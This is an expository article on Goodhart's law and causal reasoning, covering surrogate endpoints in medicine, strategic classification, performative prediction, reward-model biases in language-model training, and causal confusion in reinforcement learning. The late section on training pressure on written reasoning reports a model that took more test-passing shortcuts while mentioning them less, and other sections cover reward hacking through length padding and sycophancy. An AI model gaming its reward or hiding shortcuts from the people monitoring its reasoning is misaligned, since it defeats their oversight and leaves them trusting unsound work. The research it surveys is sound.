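In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, each patient is type A or type B and has either a low or a high reading on a blood test. A high reading helps type A patients and harms type B patients. A drug raises readings only in type B patients, and it affects survival only through the reading.

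| | Type A (600) | Type B (400) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival if all readings were set low | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Survival if all readings were set high | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| Share with a high reading, without the drug | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Share with a high reading, with the drug | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Survivors without the drug | 390 | 304 | 694 |
| Survivors with the drug | 390 | 264 | 654 |

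Setting everyone's reading high instead of low would raise the survival rate by 10 percentage points, and the drug raises the share of high readings by 20 percentage points. Multiplying the two suggests that the drug saves 20 people in 1,000, but it kills 40. Although a high reading helps patients on average, the drug raises the reading in exactly those patients whom a high reading harms.

Tyler VanderWeele (2013) identified three routes to the paradox. The first is a direct effect, in which the drug harms patients by a path that bypasses the surrogate, as torcetrapib and the heart rhythm drugs probably did. The second is the mismatch between patients shown in the table. The third is confounding. When researchers judge the surrogate's benefit by correlation alone, a shared cause can make a harmful surrogate look helpful, as dedication did for overtime.

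*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule the paradox out:

- Among treated patients, and among untreated ones, a higher surrogate value goes with a better outcome.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, or at least not downwards.
- At every value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

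The example meets the first two conditions. Without the drug, 76% of patients with high readings survive, compared with 65% of those with low readings. With the drug, 70% and 59% survive. Survival is lower at both readings, so the third condition fails, even though the drug has no side effects. The drug has changed which patients have which reading. For instance, most treated patients with low readings are now type A, who do badly when their reading is low.

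The blood tests could not have revealed this. Checking the third condition requires comparing the survival of treated and untreated patients, which a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes this objection to earlier criteria and proposes others. It shows that a surrogate's average effect on the outcome must exceed a certain threshold, not merely be positive, so a surrogate with a large benefit is safer than one with a small benefit.

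### Predicting long-term results from several surrogates

A single measurement can miss much of what a treatment does. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang combine several short-term measurements into one prediction. They use two sets of data. An experiment records the treatment and the short-term results, while a separate set of records, which need not include the treatment, contains both short-term and long-term results. The method has three steps:

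1. In the separate records, fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted value is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

The result equals the treatment's long-term effect under three assumptions. The experiment must assign treatment at random, or as good as random after adjusting for recorded differences between people. Given the short-term results, the long-term outcome must be independent of the treatment, which is Prentice's fourth condition applied to the whole set of short-term results. The relation between short-term and long-term results must also be the same in both data sets, and a change in policy or circumstances could alter it.

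Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. They could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years from employment in the first year and a half alone, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. This was a favourable case because early employment is part of the long-term outcome and probably a cause of later employment.

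The index can fail in the example with two kinds of patient. A formula fitted to untreated patients predicts 76% survival for those with high readings and 65% for those with low ones. Applied to the treated group, 58% of whom have high readings, it predicts 71.5% survival overall, compared with 69.4% without the drug. The index therefore shows a 2-point gain in survival even though the drug causes a 4-point loss. Adding a measurement that distinguished type A from type B would correct the error, but someone would have to know that the distinction mattered.

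### Drugs approved on a surrogate

The United States Food and Drug Administration can grant *accelerated approval* to a drug based on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, while the company runs further trials to confirm a benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer drug uses given this approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in 20 of them (43%), but 29 (63%) had gained regular approval. Some of the other trials were unfinished, so 43% is a minimum for how often the drugs help, though it is still low for treatments that patients had been taking for years.

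Results from 2026 show that genetic support for a surrogate does not guarantee success either. Genetic studies have long pointed to lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle, as a cause of heart disease. The drug pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by 78% in a trial of more than 8,300 people with cardiovascular disease, but the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports no change in how soon they had heart attacks, strokes or other major events. *What we can learn from “slam dunk” trials that failed* (Schwitzer, 2026) describes another disappointing result from the same conference, for a drug that targets IL-6, a protein involved in inflammation.

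NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) lists possible explanations for the Lp(a) result. Lp(a) may be a marker of some other cause. Treatment may have come too late, or the patients' Lp(a) levels may have been too low for them to benefit. The problem may also be the drug. In an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, the cardiologist Kausik Ray still considers Lp(a) a cause but is less sure that lowering it will prevent heart attacks in patients like these.

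Both of his views can be right. A gene variant changes Lp(a) from birth. The drug changed it for only a few years, in people whose arteries were already diseased and whose other risks doctors were treating. These are different interventions on the same variable, and the relation between Lp(a) and heart attacks may hold under the first but not the second. The evidence for LDL is stronger because trials in adults have confirmed the genetic findings.

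That record was behind the July 2026 approval of enlicitide, the first approved pill that lowers LDL by blocking the protein PCSK9. In two trials with 3,207 adults, it reduced LDL by 56% and 59% after 24 weeks, but no trial had yet shown its effect on heart attacks. Ray argues that the benefit will follow from the fall in LDL, as it has for treatments that work by five different pathways, including injected drugs that also block PCSK9. This argument is much better than any made for HDL, because it rests on trials of closely related drugs.

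It does not rule out an unexpected harm, which trials of this size and length could easily miss. Suppose a trial split 3,200 people evenly into two groups, with the same death rates as in the torcetrapib trial. Over 24 weeks, one would expect about six deaths with the drug and four without it, a difference that chance alone would often produce.

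## Telling gaming from improvement when people respond to a score

People scored by a lender or a school usually care about the result, and they change the features behind the score themselves. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives the example of car insurers that charge less to drivers who have completed a driving course. New drivers then take the course to get the discount. If the course teaches safer driving, they will have fewer accidents. If it had only attracted drivers who were already careful, the new drivers will get the discount and crash as often as before.

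Changing a feature that causes the goal is *improvement*, while changing one that only correlates with it is *gaming*. Early research on strategic classification, the study of scores that people respond to, ignored this difference. *Strategic Classification* (2015) treated people's responses as gaming and looked for scores that stay accurate despite it.

### One score on two causal graphs

Suppose a lender scores shopkeepers on their savings (S) and on how regularly they charge their phones (C), each recorded as a difference from the average. Carefulness (X), which the lender cannot see, affects both charging and repayment (G):

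C = X + noise
G = S + 3X + noise

S and X are independent, each with variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.5 in C and 1 in G. The score that best predicts repayment in past records is M = S + 2C. Charging gets twice the weight of savings because charging is the lender's only evidence of carefulness.

The lender now publishes the score. Each shopkeeper has one unit of effort, which can raise either S or C by 1. Under S + 2C, raising C adds 2 to the score and raising S adds 1, so every shopkeeper puts the effort into charging their phone.

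| Score | Error variance on past records | Where the effort goes | Change in average score | Change in average repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S + 2C | 4 | Charging | +2 | 0 |
| 1.6S + 1.5C | 4.7 | Savings | +1.6 | +1 |
| S | 10 | Savings | +1 | +1 |

The most accurate score puts all the effort into a feature that changes nothing. A slightly less accurate one, with a little more weight on savings than on charging, puts all of it into savings. (Real people would switch less sharply, because extra effort on one feature usually brings diminishing returns.)

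The lender cannot determine from past records which of these scores to use. Suppose carefulness plays no part and a charged phone brings in orders, so that G = S + 2C + noise, with a noise variance of 4. If C has the same distribution as before, this model generates the same records. S + 2C is again the most accurate score, and shopkeepers again respond by charging their phones, but now average repayment rises by 2, so on this graph charging a phone is improvement rather than gaming.

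### Why rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a score f encourages as

I(f) = (average G after people respond to f) − (average G before)

They prove that anyone who can reliably design scores with I(f) > 0 can also work out which way causal arrows point. For the proof, they assume a solver that takes past records and the cost of changing each feature, and either returns a score that encourages improvement or reports that none exists.

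In their running example, software engineers who contribute more to open-source projects tend to be more skilled. An analyst knows that an arrow joins contributions and skill, but not its direction, and can use the solver to find out:

1. Name skill as the goal.
2. Set the costs so that changing contributions is free and changing anything else is prohibitively expensive. People who respond to a score will then change only their contributions.
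3. Ask the solver for a score. If contributions cause skill, some change in contributions raises average skill, and a score can reward exactly that change, so the solver must return one. If skill causes contributions, no change in contributions affects skill, so the solver must report that no such score exists.

One question per arrow is enough to determine the direction of every arrow in the graph. Observational data often don't determine these directions, as with the staff course, so no solver can succeed in every case using only past records and costs.

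The proof assumes that for every cause, some change in it raises the average of its effect. This can fail, for instance if the cause changes only the spread of its effect. Miller and colleagues say that their theorem is not a hardness result, because a designer may already know the causes or be able to experiment. The solver in the proof must also handle any goal and any costs, whereas a lender with a single goal may only need to know that savings help people repay.

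A designer who knows what causes the goal can still base the score on other features. Exam marks don't cause knowledge, but a score based on marks encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to raise them. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example of this kind, so checking whether a score uses only causal features doesn't reliably show what it encourages.

### How people divide their effort

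In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when a score can make the desired action the most rewarding one. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the resulting features.

In their example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to the test mark and 2 to the homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying. If test and homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If every hour spent on an activity adds the same number of points, studying is best whenever the test's share of the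 grade is between one third and two thirds.

Suppose that an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark. Twenty minutes of cheating and twenty of copying produce the same two marks and leave twenty minutes to spare. No grading scheme in which higher marks never lower the grade can then make students study. In general, an evaluator can get people to put all their effort into one action only if no mixture of other actions produces the same features, or better ones, with less effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any scheme of this kind works, so does a weighted sum of the features.

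The evaluator must already have causal knowledge of how each action affects each feature and which actions are worth encouraging. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who may not fully understand the causal graph or the score. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) reports that a series of classifiers can encourage improvement in the long run even if no improving action takes less effort than gaming.

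### Learning causes by publishing scores

The lender could run an experiment to test whether charging matters. Shavit and colleagues point out that publishing a score is an intervention, since it changes what people do and the decision-maker can then observe the outcomes. To find the score that raises outcomes most, they publish one score per feature, each rewarding only that feature. These scores can all be published at the same time to different parts of the population.

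The lender would randomly divide shopkeepers into three groups and reward savings in the first, phone charging in the second and neither in the third. Compared with the unrewarded group, average repayment would be 1 higher in the savings group and no higher in the charging group. If charged phones brought in orders, average repayment would be 2 higher in the charging group. The lender doesn't need to observe carefulness, for the same reason that a randomised trial of the staff course doesn't need to measure motivation.

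This method measures the effect of whatever people do to raise a feature, which may differ from the effect of the feature itself. Shavit and colleagues mention a driver who buys a new car. The new car has a better safety rating, but a crash in it costs more. An insurer that rewarded safety ratings would see the net effect on its costs, which is what it needs to choose a score.

They distinguish three objectives: raising outcomes, predicting outcomes after people have responded, and estimating the true effect of each feature. One score may not achieve all three. In the lender's case, the score S + 2C − 2 predicts best after people have responded. It subtracts the 2 points that everyone gains by charging, but it does not raise outcomes.

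Under some conditions, ordinary retraining also reveals causes. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) studies a decision-maker who repeatedly fits a regression to new data and publishes the result. Two features may have moved together so closely in the past that no regression could separate their effects. People responding to the score may change one without the other, and in this model the estimates eventually reach the true effects.

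Retraining would not help the lender, because carefulness is hidden. Every shopkeeper raises C by 1, so a regression on the new records gives S + 2C − 2, with the same weights as before. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) addresses this by using the published score as an *instrument*, a variable that changes a feature and affects the outcome only through that feature. If raising the weight on charging increases C by 1 and repayment by 0, the estimated effect of charging is 0/1 = 0, whereas the regression gave 2. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that this method and the one from Bechavod and colleagues apply only to regression, which predicts a quantity such as the amount repaid. Many lenders make a yes-or-no decision instead.

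### Why a stable score need not be a good one

If the lender publishes the corrected score, S + 2C − 2, shopkeepers respond as before and the next regression returns the same formula. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such a score *performatively stable*. Performative prediction covers any prediction that changes the data it is meant to predict, and it has two standard ideas of success:

- A score is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible performative risk, which is a score's average error on the data that arise when that score is in use.
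- A score is *performatively stable* if no other score has a lower error on the data that the published score produces.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable if the data that results from using it cannot show that it is suboptimal. A lender who checks a stable score against new records will therefore find no reason to change it. The lender's corrected score is also optimal, since no other score would predict repayment better once people had responded to it. It still doesn't raise repayment, because stability and optimality are both defined only in terms of prediction error.

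A stable score can also predict badly. Suppose an agency forecasts a bank's chance of surviving the year, and depositors withdraw their money if the forecast is low. The true chance of survival is twice the forecast minus 50 percentage points, but never below 0% or above 100%.

| Forecast | True chance of survival | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
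| 60% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

A forecast of 50% is stable because it matches the chance of survival it produces, but it has the largest expected error of any forecast. An agency that starts at 60% and keeps correcting its forecast will move to 70%, 90% and then 100%, and the bank will survive. If it starts at 40%, it will move to 30%, 10% and then 0%, and the bank will fail. Its final forecast is perfectly accurate in both cases. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that even when there is only one stable score, that score can have the highest performative risk of all, and its error can exceed the lowest achievable error by any amount.

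Retraining converges to a nearly optimal score if the data change smoothly enough as the score changes and the error function is suitably curved. Otherwise it may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example with an optimum but no stable point. Such cases arise when people respond abruptly to changes in the score, which the paper notes is common where people act on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

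Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a case with three features, in which some people could change their behaviour much more easily than others. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, but the next round brought it back to 4,200. After a thousand rounds, the formula was still alternating between high and low weights on the feature that was easiest to change. A formula chosen to account for people's responses had an error of about 7.

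Using causes of the goal as features can also improve accuracy. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) shows that a classifier based on causal features can be as accurate as possible if hidden factors make the outcome uncertain in only a limited range of cases and people are willing to change enough to leave that range. For example, if repayment is hard to predict only for people with middling savings, a score that rewards saving can lead them to save enough that nearly all of them repay.

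### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their approach on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyan lenders base decisions about small loans on how applicants use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to traits it predicted, such as income.

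In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment, and their phone use in those weeks served as a baseline. In other weeks, the app paid them for a randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. These payments showed which behaviours were easy to change. For each extra cent offered, people sent about 25 more texts a week but called only 0.5 more people during working hours.

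The researchers then compared two kinds of formula for predicting a trait. They fitted the standard formula to people's normal behaviour. For the robust formula, they used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond and set the weights accordingly. For example, the standard formula for income deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text, while the robust one deducted 0.11 cents. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having the trait. The researchers randomly assigned the formula and whether participants were told what it was.

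| Typical payment error, all traits | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust formula and disclosing it limited the increase to 9.3%. The difference between the two disclosed formulas is statistically significant for all traits together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone. Even without gaming, phone use predicted the traits weakly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income.

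Among people who did not know the formula, about 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what it rewarded, though many of these estimates were imprecise. Among people who knew the formula, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction. Secrecy therefore reduced gaming here, but it would also stop people from learning which improvements a score rewards.

The experiment tested only whether the formula protected against gaming. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), says that its model leaves out behaviours that cause the outcome. Making more phone calls to look rich does not raise anyone's income. The robust formula could therefore make the payments more accurate, but it could not make the participants better off in the way a score that rewarded saving might.

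## Training language models on signs of quality

During training, an optimisation algorithm changes a language model to raise its score, much as a borrower makes changes to raise theirs. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer.

Training has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

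P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that people prefer answer A, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The goal is the quality of the answers, and the proxy is the score.

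Informative answers tend to be both longer and better (length ← informativeness → quality). A reward model reads the whole text and could in principle score informativeness, but length is much easier to detect. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens (words or pieces of words). Raters may also like long answers for their length alone. In that case length causes the preference without causing quality, and even a reward model that predicted every preference correctly would reward padding.

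### Choosing long answers and writing longer ones

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this graph as their example of causal Goodhart. They call causal Goodhart a generalisation of regressional Goodhart, in which optimisation partly selects for noise, and they expected the two to look similar in their experiments. With simple noise, as in the downstream model, the goal still rises, but more slowly than the proxy.

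On this graph, selecting the longest answer affects quality just as it would with noise, but other ways of lengthening answers can have different effects. In the shared-cause model from earlier, let X be informativeness, M length and G quality, and suppose the reward model scores only length. If a language model writes eight answers and the reward model picks the longest, that answer has an average length of about 2 and an average quality of about 1. Training the language model to pad every answer to M = 2 leaves average quality at 0, while training it to write more informative answers (X = 2) raises average quality to 2.

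Reinforcement learning could do either. Each update resembles selection, because it favours the higher-scoring answers among those the model just wrote. But the updated model writes the next batch, so after many updates its answers can be longer than any it wrote at the start.

Gao and colleagues compared picking the best of n answers with reinforcement learning. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised against the smaller models with each method. The gold score first rose and then fell, which the simple noise described above cannot explain. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produced answers unlike those in the reward models' training data.

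At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning at first achieved a lower gold score than picking the best of n, as expected if it were padding answers. But its gold score later reached a higher peak, so the comparison does not show whether it was padding them. The gold model had also learned from human comparisons. If it rewarded length too, padding would have raised both scores and looked like an improvement.

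Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran a more direct test with language models of 7 billion parameters. They tried both picking the longest of eight answers and reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Other language models, simulating human raters, then compared the answers from each method with the starting model's. The table gives average length in tokens and the share of comparisons won.

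| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Longest of eight | 141; 48% | 249; 57% | 117; 52% |
| Reinforcement learning on length | 118; 56% | 252; 59% | 98; 64% |
| The same without the KL penalty | 167; 53% | 248; 58% | 163; 51% |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 230; 58% | 257; 58% | 94; 63% |

On web questions and conversation, picking the longest of eight answers achieved almost nothing, while training for length produced answers that raters preferred. Padding would have produced the opposite pattern. The trained model's answers were shorter than the longest of eight, so the simulated raters' taste for length cannot explain the difference. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive text, so the model writes longer answers by being more descriptive. If so, training on length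 changed a common cause of length and quality. Judging by the selection results, length was also often a poor guide to quality among several answers to the same question.

### How much of the reward came from length

To measure the contribution of length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after ordinary training into bins 20 tokens wide. Answers in the same bin have similar lengths, so length can explain little of any rise in reward within a bin. These rises accounted for 2% of the total gain on web questions, 27% in conversation and 53% on technical questions, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. The web and technical figures are less reliable because the old and new answers hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, the three shares were 15%, 19% and 57%. The method counts a gain as due to length even when the longer answer is also more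 informative, so it does not show that the added length was padding.

The reward models amplified a small bias towards longer answers in their data. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% of web comparisons, 60% of technical ones and 63% of conversations. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The models had low confidence on most training pairs. On the pairs where they had high confidence, including those they got wrong, they mostly scored the longer answer higher.

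Length still correlates with reward in more recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 in a model with 8 billion parameters. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better.

Length is the easiest correlate to measure, but Liu and colleagues also list bold type, bullet points and stock openings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as jargon and vagueness correlate with human preferences in training data, and that reward models rely on them too much. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Sycophancy can also arise from a shared cause. If users are right 80% of the time, correct answers usually agree with them, and a reward model can learn to give higher scores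 to answers that agree. A language model that always agreed would then be wrong in the other 20% of cases.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

A reward model can predict preferences well and still be a bad target for optimisation. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) showed this with simulated robots, where the true reward was known. Tien, He and colleagues trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

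| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the robot that failed more often scored higher on the learned reward, so the optimisation had worked but its target was wrong.

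In the feeding task, almost every recorded attempt brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast arm movements had been slightly correlated with success, and the robot spun its arm instead of reaching.

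Removing irrelevant variables such as speed greatly improved the reaching robot but not the feeding one. The spoon's position does affect whether the patient gets fed, but the feeding robot's reward model used the wrong formula for it. Leaving out a relevant variable was worse. When the reward model had no data on the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

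Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for moving away from situations in the training data. Its performance got worse, so the benefit of the KL penalty in the experiments on length may not carry over to other tasks.

### Teaching a reward model to ignore correlates

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal repairs into those that weaken the influence of spurious features on the reward and those that strengthen the influence of real ones. A simple way to weaken the influence of length is to discard comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this, with mixed results. On technical questions, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. A language model trained on the new reward wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and raters preferred its answers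 to those of an ordinarily trained model 57% of the time. On web questions, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. In conversation, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed.

Balancing also requires knowing which feature to balance. Liu and colleagues avoid this by borrowing answers from other prompts. They first prove that ordinary comparisons cannot always show whether a feature such as length influences preferences. If length and quality were perfectly correlated, any division of credit between them would fit the data equally well. They then add two kinds of comparison:

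1. They pair an answer to the prompt with an answer borrowed from another prompt and label the first as better, however long or well formatted the second is.
2. They pair two borrowed answers and label them a tie, even if one is much longer.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Using the new reward model to train a language model raised the language model's win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% on a benchmark that adjusts for length.

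Liu and colleagues claim that training on the enlarged data removes the arrow from such features to the preference. This seems too strong, because a network could learn to check whether both answers address the prompt and reward length only when they do. It would then fit all the added comparisons but still favor length in the original ones, where the bias matters. The improved results suggest that training did not fully produce this solution, but the added data do not rule it out.

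Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add comparisons in which one real aspect of quality changes at a time. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the preference label.
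3. The same pairs, and the original ones, also appear under an unrelated question with the label "tie". A clearer rewrite may also be shorter, for example, and the tie teaches the reward model not to credit the change in length.
4. An ordinary reward model screens the new pairs, and only those it gets wrong or is unsure about go into training with the original data.

Step 2 approximates an intervention on a single attribute. Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also gave consistent gains in picking the best of n answers as n grew, although this doesn't test what happens when reinforcement learning changes how a model writes.

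Crome needs a correct list of the features that make an answer good, though it doesn't need a list of spurious ones. If the language model listed "thoroughness" and improved it by adding text, the new comparisons would train the reward model to favor length. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites are imperfect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* takes the opposite approach and rewrites rejected answers to add a known flaw. This reduced reward models' bias on all five features tested, most of all for jargon and vagueness, but it requires knowing the flaws in advance.

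Halving an answer's length without changing anything else is very hard, so *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) penalises statistical dependence between the reward and an unwanted feature. Someone has to name that feature, whereas invariant risk minimisation finds unstable features by comparing environments. The paper describes independence as necessary but not sufficient for true invariance.

Whether a reward's correlation with length needs to be penalized depends on the causal graph. In the shared-cause model, a reward equal to informativeness (X) would be ideal, because padding could not raise it. But the penalty would count against this reward, because it has a correlation of 0.71 with length (M). The reward X − 0.5M is independent of length but falls by half a point for each unit of length added. A language model trained on it could increase its reward by cutting useful material along with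 the padding.

Other methods separate the two influences inside the reward model or correct its output. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* splits the model's internal representation in two and trains one part to contain no information about preferences, so that the reward depends on the other. *CoLD* (2025) estimates how much the length of a step in a mathematical solution affects the step's score and subtracts that amount. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts the neurons associated with five kinds of bias in a reward model that has already been trained.

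Such corrections can fail on new data. In *One Bias After Another*, a length correction raised the correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44 when applied to data unlike those used to develop it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not end it, because the models often shared the same errors.

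### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check that reasoning for signs of shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the task. Mentioning a shortcut is an effect of taking one, so a model can stop mentioning shortcuts and still take them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at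 the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure caused the fall in mentions. The comparison does not show that the pressure caused the rise in shortcuts, which ordinary training might have produced anyway.

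## Mistaking correlates for causes when learning from recorded behaviour

An AI system can learn the wrong thing from records of past actions even when its reward is exactly what its designer wants, so this problem is separate from that of a reward model that learns to score length. The records show what followed each action, but the system may not see what caused the action, such as motivation in the staff course example. If the system sees everything that influenced the recorded actions, the recorded results for each situation match what it would get by acting itself. Otherwise, the two can differ.

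### The dog and the barometer

Ashton built a small test of whether standard reinforcement learning makes this mistake. A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. It can see a barometer with a button that sets the next reading to high. In each period, pressure is high or low with equal probability, and both the current reading and the next period's weather match it 90% of the time:

reading ← pressure → next weather
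button press → next reading

The dog can wait, press the button, leave with a coat or leave without one. It loses 1 point each time it waits or presses the button, and the episode ends when it leaves.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 4 | −8 |
| No coat | −8 | 8 |

A genuine high reading means an 82% chance of sun, so leaving without a coat earns 5.12 points on average. After a low reading, leaving with a coat earns 1.84. After a press, the reading is high whatever the pressure, so the chance of sun is 50% and leaving without a coat earns 0. If the dog always leaves without a coat when it sees a high reading, its average reward depends on what it does when it sees a low one (ignoring a small discount for delay):

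| Response to a low reading | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Wait until the reading is high | 4.12 |
| Leave with a coat | 3.48 |
| Press the button, then leave without a coat | 2.06 |

Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each with the pressure hidden. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. DQN is *off-policy*, meaning it uses stored experience to estimate the value of the best policy, whichever policy produced that experience. A2C is *on-policy* and learns only from the policy it is currently following. DQN learned to press the button in all ten runs, with a mean reward of 2.05, while A2C learned to wait in all ten, with a mean of 4.15. When Ashton let DQN see the pressure, it learned to wait for high pressure every time.

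He suggests that DQN failed because its memory did not record the previous action. When the dog intervened on the barometer by pressing the button, the memory stored the resulting high reading together with genuine ones. Suppose three in ten of the stored high readings followed a press. Leaving without a coat on a high reading then appears to earn 0.7 × 5.12 = 3.58 points. Pressing the button loses 1 point but always produces a high reading. It therefore appears to be worth 3.58 − 1 = 2.58 points, more than the 1.84 from wearing the coat, although it is actually worth −1.

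If the memory had included the previous action, DQN could have learned separate values for the two kinds of high reading, 5.12 and 0. Ashton accepts that this might solve the problem here, but he expects hidden causes in real applications to have effects that outlast any history a designer adds. He was surprised that A2C succeeded. He suggests that on-policy learning helps because the current policy carries information about which actions came before, but says the result may be an artefact of this environment. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can commit causal Goodhart, but not how often this happens, because it used only one tiny environment.

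### More information and worse driving

In imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from video showing the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. A second network, trained with the dashboard hidden, learns to brake for pedestrians.

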